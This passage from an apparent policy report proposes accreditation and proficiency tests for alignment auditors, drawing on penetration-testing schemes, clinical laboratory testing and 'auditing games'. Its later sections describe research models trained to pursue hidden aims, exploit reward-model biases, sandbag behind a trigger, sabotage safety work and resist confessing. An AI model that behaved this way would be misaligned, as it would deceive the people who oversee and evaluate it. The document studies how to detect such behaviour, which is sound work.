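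NCSC also looks at real work. A company applying to join CHECK submits two recent reports by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme, which runs some of the exams. An approved company's contracts must let it give NCSC a copy of any CHECK report. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, tells testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews.

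This is probably the part of CHECK most worth copying. An exam shows how someone performs on a day they have prepared for, while a sample of reports shows how they work when a client is waiting. NCSC's rules for the reports are useful too:

- The tester must confirm that a weakness is real wherever possible.
- The report must list any restrictions the customer imposed and any change to the scope during the test.
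- If the customer insists on a test that the company considers inappropriate, the report must record the company's advice and the customer's decision.
- Testers may use automated tools, but a report that leans heavily on them without enough interpretation fails the standard.

An alignment accreditor could adopt all four with few changes. The last is a better rule for AI investigators and judges than OffSec's ban.

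### What banks must ask of their testers

Banks face a more demanding kind of test, in which hired testers imitate the criminals or spies most likely to target the bank. The testers attack live systems, so an incompetent one could stop payments or damage data. Financial regulators have therefore set rules about who may do the work.

British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires a bank to hire accredited companies, which must employ people who have passed CREST's exams in simulated attacks. These people sign off all the major work. A full assessment takes about nine to twelve months.

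The European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities use a similar framework called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the largest banks, at least every three years, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out what a bank must check before it hires outside testers:

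- The company provides at least five references from earlier penetration tests or simulated attacks.
- The team has a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each.
- Team members have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them.
- The company has insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.
- The testers provide detailed CVs and copies of suitable certificates.

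DORA itself does not require certification. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, testers may instead follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. EU regulators thus put more weight on experience, and British regulators put more on exams. Experience is easier to check, but a tester can have five years of it and still do mediocre work.

The EU's experience rule would be almost impossible for alignment auditors to meet today. METR's list of evaluation reports starts in March 2023, so even someone who worked on the first one has less than four years' experience of this kind. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission allows a bank to hire testers who don't meet the rule, if the bank takes steps to reduce the extra risk and records them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) also allows a test manager from the authority to stop the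 bank from signing the contract. An accreditor of alignment auditors would need a similar exception, and would have to use it for most of its first applicants.

CBEST also has a rule against pressuring testers, which would work well for audits of AI developers. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left weak systems out of scope, warned its security staff about the test, altered the report or pressed for a good result. Banks must also report testers who manipulate the process or use underqualified staff.

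Warning security staff about a test would spoil it because, as the Commission points out, staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Evaluation awareness in a model poses the same difficulty, except that a bank can keep the test secret by telling only a small group and using a code name.

### Exam notes leaked from a member company

In August 2020, someone posted about 400 files on GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the name of NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member. The files included notes that candidates had written from memory after taking CREST exams. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

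*CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the inquiry. CREST's chair, who was a director at NCC Group, stepped aside from it. CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. The investigator found exam-related content in 25 of the files. The investigator also found that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had made notes based on them.

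CREST held NCC Group responsible as the employer but found no evidence that the company had known about or approved of the practice, and did not expel it. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that CREST saw no anomalies suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had gained an advantage, and that nobody identified who posted the files.

The lack of anomalies is only mildly reassuring, because a fairly good candidate who had seen the questions would pass, and their result might look like anyone else's. Outsiders also had trouble judging the inquiry. CREST published a final report in August 2021 but kept the investigator's full report confidential because it contained information given in confidence. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes the anger this caused among security professionals.

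CREST updated the exams and imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group. It also promised members clearer guidance on acceptable training and began adding declarations about training material to its accreditation process. Brian Honan, who founded a security consultancy, told Muncaster that this was not enough because the industry had no good way to hold individuals, companies or certification bodies accountable.

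Alignment auditing would be more vulnerable to this kind of cheating. Most candidates would come from a handful of organisations, each with a strong interest in its staff passing, and the examiners would often be former colleagues. Some CREST candidates talked about the exam despite having signed confidentiality agreements, so an exam board should assume that candidates will describe the tasks to their colleagues, and make sure that this does not help those colleagues pass.

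CREST drew the panel that considered the investigator's findings from its executive, which its member companies elect. In a field as small as alignment auditing, a panel chosen this way would consist almost entirely of the accused company's partners and rivals, so most of its members should come from outside the field.

### Do certified testers find more?

The schemes offer mostly indirect evidence that their exams work. The Bank of England's guide says that regulators assessed the exams for CBEST testers and accepted them as a demonstration of skill. This expert opinion has some value, but it does not measure how testers perform after passing.

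A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counts 469 successful tactics in 13 CBEST assessments, or about 36 per assessment. Accredited testers therefore find many weaknesses in banks, but uncertified testers might have found as many, and nobody knows how many weaknesses the testers missed. Outsiders also have difficulty judging OffSec's exam, because OffSec does not release its pass rate or the number of people who hold its certificates.

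A good comparison would give certified and uncertified testers the same systems, with known weaknesses, and count how many of those weaknesses each group finds. The two groups should have similar experience, because people who choose to take a hard exam may already be better testers than those who don't.

An accreditor of alignment auditors could begin testing whether its exam predicts good audit work with the first group of candidates. It could keep every score, including failing ones, and later compare the scores with independent reviewers' assessments of the candidates' work on real audits. If high scorers did no better than low scorers, the accreditor would know that it had to change the exam.

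### An exam for alignment auditors

The following exam design borrows from all these schemes. It would take three days, which is long for an exam but short compared with a real audit.

1. **Investigation (two days).** The candidate examines a model and a set of company records they have not seen before. They may use AI tools. If they get stuck, an examiner can give them a missing fact at the cost of some marks, so that they can still show their skill at later steps. Bank testers get similar help, known as a "leg-up".
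2. **Report (one morning).** The candidate writes up the findings, how confident they are in each, and what they could not check. An examiner then tries to repeat one finding from the report alone.
3. **Questions (one afternoon).** Two examiners from different organisations challenge the report. They might reveal that the model had recognised one of the tests, and ask which conclusions the candidate would now change.

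Every sitting needs new tasks, not just computer-generated copies of old ones. CREST gives each candidate a unique copy of its practical lab, but a unique copy can still contain weaknesses that earlier candidates have described. With only a few dozen candidates a year, an exam board could hold two or three sittings, give everyone in a sitting the same tasks at the same time, and publish the tasks afterwards. Notes from old exams would then be ordinary study material available to every trainee. However, someone would have to keep building new tasks, which might include models that a developer has deliberately trained to have a hidden aim.

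Marking would be harder than in penetration testing, because candidates can rarely produce conclusive proof of an alignment finding. Examiners should therefore give most of the marks for reasoning, and should mark separately before comparing scores, as the NRC's boards do. A candidate who notices a suspicious pattern, tests an innocent explanation and remains unsure may deserve more marks than one who guesses the right answer. Candidates should lose marks for claiming more than the evidence supports, even if the claim turns out to be true.

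The exam should also include at least one task with nothing to find. Every machine in the OSCP+ has a way in, so a candidate who is stuck knows to keep looking. An auditor examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop and what to report if they find nothing.

Even a well-designed exam can show only that someone found what the examiners had hidden, in a few days and with the access provided. It is weak evidence that the person would notice a kind of misbehaviour no examiner had thought of, or stand up to a developer that was withholding records. Passing should therefore be one requirement alongside supervised audits, and the certificate should list the date and the kinds of task completed. Three years between exams would also be too long for alignment auditors. A penetration tester who qualified in 2023 can still use much of what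 they learned about computer networks, but an alignment auditor who qualified that year would have trained on models that could hardly tell when they were being tested.

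## Testing organisations with known samples: clinical laboratories

American clinical laboratories must take proficiency tests about three times a year, whereas penetration testers renew their certificates every few years. In a proficiency test, a laboratory analyses samples whose correct results the organiser already knows. This tests the whole organisation, from the person who unpacks the sample to the one who types in the result. An accreditor of alignment auditors would want a similar test, but it would share the main weakness of proficiency testing, which is that laboratories take more care with a sample when they know it is a test.

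### How a laboratory gets its certificate

In February 1987, the Wall Street Journal published an article by Walter Bogdanich about errors in medical laboratories. It opened with the death of Janice Johnson, a 34-year-old mother of two, from cancer. Much of it was about Pap smears, in which laboratory staff examine cells from a woman's cervix under a microscope for early signs of cancer. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which argues for less regulation, calls the press coverage "naive and sometimes sensational". According to the health department's Office of Inspector General, Congress held hearings on the quality of laboratory testing after concerns about smears, drug tests, cholesterol tests and AIDS tests. In October 1988, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA).

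CLIA covers laboratories that test human samples to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. Those that do only simple, low-risk tests face few requirements. All others register and are then inspected, usually every two years. A laboratory can choose government inspection, usually by a state agency, and receive a certificate of compliance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme. Or it can choose a private accreditor that CMS has approved and receive a certificate of accreditation. Regulators sometimes close laboratories. According to CDC, the federal public health agency, they shut ten smear laboratories between 1992 and 1994, less than 1% of those with certificates.

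CLIA also sets qualifications for laboratory directors. CMS has proposed letting scientists with doctorates direct laboratories that do the most complex tests without board certification, which they currently need. ADLM (2026), an association of laboratory professionals, opposes the change. If CMS goes ahead, it will depend more on inspections and proficiency tests to identify poor directors.

### Proficiency testing step by step

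About 36,000 laboratories had to take proficiency tests in January 2020. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) explains what they do:

1. The laboratory enrols with an approved provider for each regulated test it performs. The provider has to be a nonprofit or a government body, under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs for Nonwaived Testing*, part of the online edition of the federal rules.
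2. The provider sends five samples for each test, usually three times a year.
3. Staff test the samples as they would a patient's and report the results. A late report scores zero.
4. The provider grades the results. CMS or the laboratory's accreditor monitors the scores.
5. The laboratory investigates every wrong answer, even if it passed. If it failed, it must fix the cause and check whether it also gave patients wrong results during that period.

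The last step is worth copying. An audit organisation that missed a hidden aim in a test should have to check its recent audits for similar mistakes.

To pass, a laboratory usually needs 80%, or four samples out of five. For blood grouping it needs 100%, since a mistake can kill a transfusion patient. A laboratory that fails two events in a row, or two out of three, has performed "unsuccessfully". The first time, CMS may require only training and technical help. After repeated failures, the laboratory may have to stop doing that test, and CMS can suspend its Medicare and Medicaid payments for six months. To resume, the laboratory must show that it has found and fixed the cause, and pass two events in a row.

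The provider decides what counts as correct partly by consensus. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, at least 80% of all participants, or of ten or more referee laboratories, generally have to agree on a result. If neither group agrees, the provider can leave the sample ungraded, and every laboratory gets an artificial 100% for it. The rules also penalise false alarms. A laboratory that correctly identifies the one harmful bacterium in a sample but also reports a second that it should not have gets half the marks.

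With only five samples in each event, the test identifies very bad laboratories fairly quickly but can take years to identify a mediocre one. A laboratory that gets each sample right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would pass an event slightly more often than not and would have a 54% chance of getting through a year without failing two of its three events. A laboratory that was right 90% of the time would have a 98% chance.

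### The rule changes of 2025

The list of regulated tests dates from 1992, and CMS was slow to update it. By the 2010s laboratories routinely measured troponin to diagnose heart attacks and haemoglobin A1c to monitor diabetes, but neither test was on the list. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) added both, three years after the agency had proposed the change. The State Hygienic Laboratory at the University of Iowa (2024) counts 29 additions and five removals, and gives 1 January 2025 as the implementation date.

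CMS also changed most grading limits from standard deviations to percentages, according to CLN, a magazine for laboratory professionals. Glucose results, for example, must now be within 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre of the target, whichever is greater. With limits based on standard deviations, the more laboratories disagree with one another, the further a laboratory can be from the target and still pass.

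In microbiology, CMS replaced its lists of example organisms with broad groups because it had found that providers generally tested only for the organisms on the lists. If an accreditor published a list of hidden aims for alignment auditors to find, it would probably have the same problem, and auditors would practise on the list.

### Testing the people who read smears

Most proficiency tests assess a laboratory as a whole, but the test for smear readers assesses individuals. It is the closest medical parallel to testing an alignment auditor's judgement. Smear readers and people who read an audit's transcripts both search a large amount of mostly normal material for the few items that matter, and the borderline cases are hard to call.

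National testing began only in 2005, 17 years after the Act. The rules required laboratories to enrol their staff in a testing programme by January 1995 if one was available in their state, but for the next ten years only one programme, in Maryland, met the requirements. Gagnon, Inhorn and colleagues (2005) report that it tested fewer than 5% of the estimated 16,000 people who did this work.

Each reader now has two hours once a year to classify ten slides as unsatisfactory, normal, low-grade abnormal, or high-grade abnormal (which includes cancer). The pass mark is 90%. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* sets out what happens to those who fail:

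- **First failure.** The reader takes another ten-slide test within 45 days.
- **Second failure.** The reader gets extra training, and the laboratory has all their new slides re-examined until they pass a 20-slide test.
- **Third failure.** The reader stops work at once. They need at least 35 hours of further education and a pass on another 20-slide test before they can start again.

A correct answer earns ten points. A reader who calls a high-grade slide normal earns nothing for it and loses five points, so one such mistake brings an otherwise perfect score down to 85, a failing score. The opposite mistake carries a much smaller penalty. A pathologist who calls one normal slide cancerous gets no points for it but can still pass with 90. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to screen slides, can make this mistake twice and still pass.

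An unsure reader therefore does better to report disease. Crothers, Booth and colleagues raise the concern in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* that the penalty leads people to see cancer in normal slides. This scoring can reasonably be defended in medicine, since a doctor can follow up a false alarm, while a missed cancer may kill. Scoring for alignment auditors should weigh false alarms and missed problems more evenly. If auditors often reported hidden aims that were not there, developers and regulators would learn to ignore them.

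The correct answers for the test slides are unusually reliable, because three pathologists must all agree on each slide and a tissue biopsy must confirm the diagnosis for precancerous and cancerous ones. Alignment auditors have no second, more reliable method like biopsy to establish an ordinary model's actual goals.

CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* (2022) and the newer *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* give the failure rates on the first attempt:

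| Group | Tested in 2005 | Failed in 2005 | Tested in 2025 | Failed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cytotechnologists | 6,530 | 7% | 3,939 | 3% |
| Pathologists whose slides a cytotechnologist screens first | 5,812 | 10% | 4,413 | 3% |
| Pathologists who screen slides alone | 468 | 33% | 183 | 16% |
| Everyone | 12,831 | 9% | 8,535 | 3% |

The improvement may mean that readers became more skilled, or just more used to the test. Westgard, a laboratory quality website, warns that rising scores on proficiency tests in general might reflect "teaching to the test". Some of the weakest readers also seem to have left, which would improve the results. CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing* suggests that the test discouraged pathologists who screen alone, though it found no solid evidence that the test improves patients' care. Driving out the weakest group may well have been useful in itself.

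The 2005 retests suggest that luck matters a lot. *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* reports that 34% of the solo pathologists who took a second test failed it, almost the same as the 33% of all solo pathologists who failed the first. Among cytotechnologists, 4% failed the second test, compared with 7% on the first. So people who had just failed did about as well as the whole group had. Some had probably studied, and some of the weakest may not have come back. But if the first test had reliably picked out the least skilled readers, we would expect many more of them to fail again. Ten slides are too few to judge a person on, and an alignment exam with three or four tasks would be even less reliable.

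### How laboratories beat the test

A laboratory must treat test samples like patients' samples, with the same staff and equipment and the same number of repeats. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition* requires the analyst and the laboratory director to sign a statement that they did so. The statement is hard to check, because an inspector may never find out if the best technician ran a sample three times and reported the average.

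Sending a sample to another laboratory leaves more evidence, and CMS punishes it severely. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing (PT) Referral Categories* (2017) sets three levels of penalty:

| What the laboratory did | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Reported another laboratory's results as its own, or sent samples out for a second time | Loses its certificate for at least a year. Its owner and operator generally cannot run a laboratory for at least a year. CMS may add a fine |
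| Got another laboratory's results before the deadline but reported its own | Suspended or limited certificate, a fine and staff training |
| Got another laboratory's results only after the deadline | A fine and staff training |

A laboratory that receives someone else's test samples must report them to its inspectors.

Until December 2012, any intentional referral meant automatic loss of the certificate and a two-year ban for the owner or operator. The Dark Report (2012), a laboratory trade publication, describes how Ohio State University's medical centre faced revocation after it reported itself for inadvertently sending out samples. Congress then gave CMS discretion over the penalty. This was sensible because a laboratory that expects to close if it admits an accident has a strong reason to keep quiet.

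### Open and blind tests

The best way to find out whether laboratories treat test samples specially is to submit some as patient samples. In a study published in 1985, the Centers for Disease Control had drug treatment clinics send prepared samples, as if they came from patients, to 13 laboratories that tested urine for the clinics. Depending on the laboratory, the results were wrong for 11% to 94% of the samples containing barbiturates and 0% to 100% of those containing cocaine. The agency concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew were tests.

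Other comparisons had similar results. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) tested 50 commercial laboratories, all volunteers, with both open and blind samples. They missed more drugs in the blind samples. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* compared the errors that 188 laboratories in New York State made when identifying fungi in open tests between 1982 and 1994 with those in a covert programme. Error rates were similar for the common yeast *Candida albicans* but significantly higher in the covert programme for several other species. The open tests used ideal specimens, which may explain part of the difference, so the laboratories were not necessarily trying harder on them.

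Blind tests are difficult to run because the sample, the paperwork and the sender all have to look ordinary. Forensic laboratories have the same problem. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests differ from real cases in their packaging and paperwork, and may inflate accuracy. But blind testing can work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center that covers work including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts spotted only 51 of the 901 blind cases the centre completed.

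Houston could do this because its quality staff sit between the police and the analysts and can add a fake case to the queue without the analysts knowing. Nobody in alignment auditing is in that position. An organisation that audits a few models a year, after months of negotiation with each developer, would notice a fake client. An accreditor could instead work with one or two of the organisation's managers to add doctored transcripts to a real audit and see whether staff, who wouldn't know about the test, flag them. The managers would have to remove the doctored transcripts before anyone wrote the report.

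### What certification caught at Theranos

Theranos, a company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. Its laboratory in Newark, California, which had a CLIA certificate, used the company's own device, the Edison, for only about a dozen kinds of test and ran the rest on other machines, many of them ordinary commercial ones.

In October 2015, John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos staff had run some proficiency samples on both the company's Edison device and commercial machines in early 2014. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker for prostate cancer. Former employees said the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, then told them to stop using the Edison for proficiency samples and to report only the commercial machines' results. If so, the reported scores did not measure the accuracy of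 the device that was producing some patients' results. Theranos denied breaking the rules.

CLIA enforcement eventually worked, but it depended on complaints from insiders. One Theranos employee complained to New York State's regulators in 2014, and another wrote to CMS in September 2015. CMS inspected the laboratory that autumn and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos voided two years of Edison results, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016.

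An audit organisation could do something similar by assigning its best people to the accreditor's test for a month, then sending a junior team to audit the next developer in a week. The accreditor should compare the staff, tools and hours used in the test with those used in recent audits. It should also give employees a way to confidentially report any differences.

### What alignment auditing has and lacks

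Laboratory proficiency testing depends on stable samples, a known right answer, many comparable laboratories and an independent provider. Alignment auditing already has stable samples and could fairly easily create an independent provider.

Models make excellent samples in one respect, because an organiser can give every auditor an identical copy, whereas blood deteriorates in the post. But the copy goes out of date. An organisation that did well on a model from 2025 might do badly on one from late 2026 that is much better at recognising when it is being tested.

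An accreditor can know the right answer for a test model only if someone has planted it, for example by training the model to have a hidden aim (see the next section). For ordinary models, an accreditor could not safely fall back on consensus as CLIA does, because several organisations use Petri and could all miss the same thing and agree on the wrong answer.

There are also too few auditors for this kind of testing. The six main organisations described earlier are fewer than CLIA's minimum of ten referee laboratories, and they do different kinds of work. If four of the six failed a test, the organiser could not easily tell whether the auditors did poor work or the test was unfair.

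No independent provider runs such tests regularly, mostly for lack of money and staff. Britain's National Physical Laboratory could plausibly run them, since its main work is measurement and it does not compete for alignment audits. UK AISI has more of the necessary expertise, but it would be testing its own peers, and someone else would have to test UK AISI.

The expert time required would limit how often an accreditor could run the test. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5 took more than a hundred hours of expert work. At that rate, CLIA's 15 samples a year would take about 1,500 hours for each organisation, which is most of one person's working year. One or two full-size samples a year seems more realistic. With so few samples, an accreditor would need several years to tell a good organisation from a lucky one by score alone, so it should also judge how each organisation reached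 its answer.

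## Testing alignment auditors on models with planted objectives

In an "auditing game", one team trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit and another team tries to find it. Auditors often succeed when every model in the game has something to find. When a game also includes clean models, auditors have sometimes flagged all of them. An accreditor could build a useful test from these games, but the test would need about 30 models rather than five, and nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to ordinary models.

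### One hidden aim and four teams

Later auditing games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it did so. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by predicting what people would like, and developers often use these scores to train the chatbot.

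Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that recommend films.
2. The researchers trained the model to exploit most of these biases. They left a few out to see whether the model would exploit those too, which would suggest a general aim rather than a list of habits. In the replication, it did.
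3. They trained the model to resist questions designed to make it confess.

Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*.

One successful method was to look inside the network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that people can often interpret, and inspected which features were active. Marks and colleagues also tried making the model write the user's next message, or continue a text about "the assistant" as if from outside. The first of these techniques revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Even 1.2% is useful, because an auditor who took 250 samples would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one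 that revealed something.

Neither trick worked on the replication once Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had trained it not to confess. The replication had the same aim as the original and three similar stages, but it used a different starting model and some different training methods. An auditor who relied on these tricks would have looked competent only on the original.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also didn't include a model without a planted objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams would report a hidden objective that wasn't there.

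### Using software to repeat the game

A human team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoided this limit by giving the same game to an AI agent many times. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent.

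Anthropic tested two other agents on other models with planted behaviours. One built tests for a behaviour a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to identify them.

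AuditBench, released in 2026, has 56 models for testing auditors, each with one of 14 planted habits. One habit is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each habit by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

The AI investigator, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, tried each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some versions and made the investigator worse on others.

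The way a habit was planted affected the investigator's success rate about as much as the choice of tools did. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded an average of 51% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest. An accreditor could therefore make the same auditor look good or bad by choosing easier or harder models. AuditBench also gives no false-alarm rate, because an attempt with nine wrong guesses and one right guess counts as a success.

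### Adding clean models

UK AISI ran a harder auditing game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It gave auditors five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Sandbagging could make a model with dangerous abilities look harmless. Both sandbagging models did badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless oddities meant to mislead the auditors. One kept using double negatives, and the other sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

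To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each clean one was. They also had to give evidence that a referee found clear.

A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and judged one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three clean models was sandbagging. They also wrote that only the model called Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

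In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single worked example restored its full performance on a test, which exposed Cedar. The team also cleared one of the clean models but became less sure about the sandbagger it had caught earlier, so it finished with two right out of five. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have done better if it had had time to try the method on every model. They also say that one team and ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

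In January 2026, Anthropic got a much better result on an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two clean versions for comparison (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits worked from the output of an automated auditing agent, which had produced about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours.

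However, nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide what they were doing, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The auditor also knew Anthropic's models and tools well, so an outsider might have needed far longer.

In the most recent study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge whether a researcher had sabotaged an AI safety project. For each audit, the auditors had AI assistance, the project's full record and 90 minutes of working time. They thought sabotage at least as likely as not in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects (55%) and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones (35%). They fully identified a specific act of sabotage in only 17% of the cases where they could have. The study tested only part of an alignment auditor's job, since nobody questioned a model,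 but reviewing a developer's records takes much the same skill.

### How many models a test needs

If an auditor has the same chance *p* of finding the planted objective in each of *n* models, and the results are independent, the chance of finding at least *m* of the objectives is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* from *m* to *n*. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of *n*.

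Suppose a mediocre auditor finds half of all planted objectives and a good one finds 80%. On a test with five planted models and a pass mark of four, the mediocre auditor would pass 19% of the time and the good one only 74%. With 20 models and a pass mark of 14, the mediocre auditor would pass about 6% of the time and the good one about 91%.

Clean models make the test stricter, and much fairer to the developers whom auditors might accuse. The last column of this table adds ten clean models and allows at most two false alarms:

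| Chance of finding a planted aim | Chance of a false alarm on a clean model | Passes with 5 planted | Passes with 20 planted | Passes with 20 planted and 10 clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 74% | 91% | 85% |
| 80% | 35% | 74% | 91% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| 50% | 35% | 19% | 6% | 2% |

The auditor in the second row finds most planted objectives but has about the same false-alarm rate as the people in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment. Without tests on clean models, this auditor would look the same as the one in the first row.

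Retakes make it easier for a mediocre auditor to pass, whatever the pass mark. If the mediocre auditor could take the five-model test three times, with new models each time, they would have a 46% chance of passing at least once. For the test with 20 planted models and no clean ones, the chance would be 16%. An accreditor should limit retakes and publish the number of attempts.

The assumption of independent results is also too generous. If an auditor's favourite tool fails on one way of planting objectives, it will probably fail on every model made that way. Suppose the 20 planted models come from four methods, with five models each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.3. By the usual formula for grouped samples, the accreditor would learn about as much from them as from nine independent models. Using more methods is therefore better than making more models with the same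 method.

An auditor who passes even the largest test may still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one frontier model in 100 has a serious hidden aim. If an auditor finds 80% of such aims and raises false alarms on 10% of clean models, only about one in 13 of its alarms would be correct. Shenoy and colleagues do the same calculation for their auditors and find that only 1.6% of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the real share of models with hidden aims, so an auditor should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

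### A proposed test

An accreditor could combine the better features of these games in the following test. The numbers are starting points, which the accreditor should adjust after a trial.

| Part of the test | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| Pool | 20 planted and 10 clean models over two years, made with at least five training methods. Some models of both kinds have harmless oddities |
| Access | Three levels: chat only; chat plus the model's written reasoning and internal activity; all of this plus training data and permission to train the model |
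| Time | Eight person-hours per model, not counting software that runs unattended |
| Answer | A verdict on each model, and up to three ranked findings with evidence and a level of confidence |
| Pass mark | Full identification of 70% of planted aims, and false alarms on no more than 20% of clean models |
| Secrecy | The auditor does not know how many models in a sitting are clean, which methods the organiser used, or which public model each one started from |
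| Replacement | All organisations examine the same models in the same month. The organiser then publishes the models and never uses them in a test again |

The pass mark of 14 out of 20 planted aims may be too high for now. The best AuditBench tool succeeded 58% of the time, and an auditor with that success rate would find at least 14 only about 20% of the time. The accreditor should first run a trial in which nobody can fail, and then set the mark. It should not make the models easier to audit just so that most applicants pass.

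The certificate should state the level of access the auditor had when tested, because a developer that offers only a chat window should not benefit from a score earned with access to training data. Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to its agent's success in the original game.

**Scoring.** Examiners should mark the written finding as well as the verdict. For the model that favours Russia's interests, "its political answers are biased" would be a partial identification, worth half a mark. A full identification would have to name Russia and show roughly when the bias appears. Shenoy and colleagues have a good rule for this: a finding counts in full only if it is precise enough for someone to fix the problem. Half marks would help the accreditor see how an auditor went wrong but would not count towards the 70%.

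The examiners should also count wrong findings, so that an auditor cannot pass by listing every fault a model could have. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) rightly defines the task as finding patterns of behaviour rather than single striking examples. It treats the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are wrong, as a key measure of reliability. An investigator that reported ten findings and got one right would have a false discovery rate of 90%.

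Some findings will be correct even though they don't match the planted objective. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, did not remove the quirks their starting model already had, so an investigator could correctly report one of those. Two examiners should check the evidence for any unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

**Quality of the models.** A planted model should show its aim reliably and otherwise behave like a normal model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest checking that the model has the planted behaviour, that it has kept its general knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and internal activity still look natural. They checked 80 planted models that other researchers had released. On average, these kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural-looking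 reasoning. An auditor might identify such models just by noticing the damage. The organiser should therefore put the clean models through a similar amount of training, so that signs of training don't reveal which models have planted aims.

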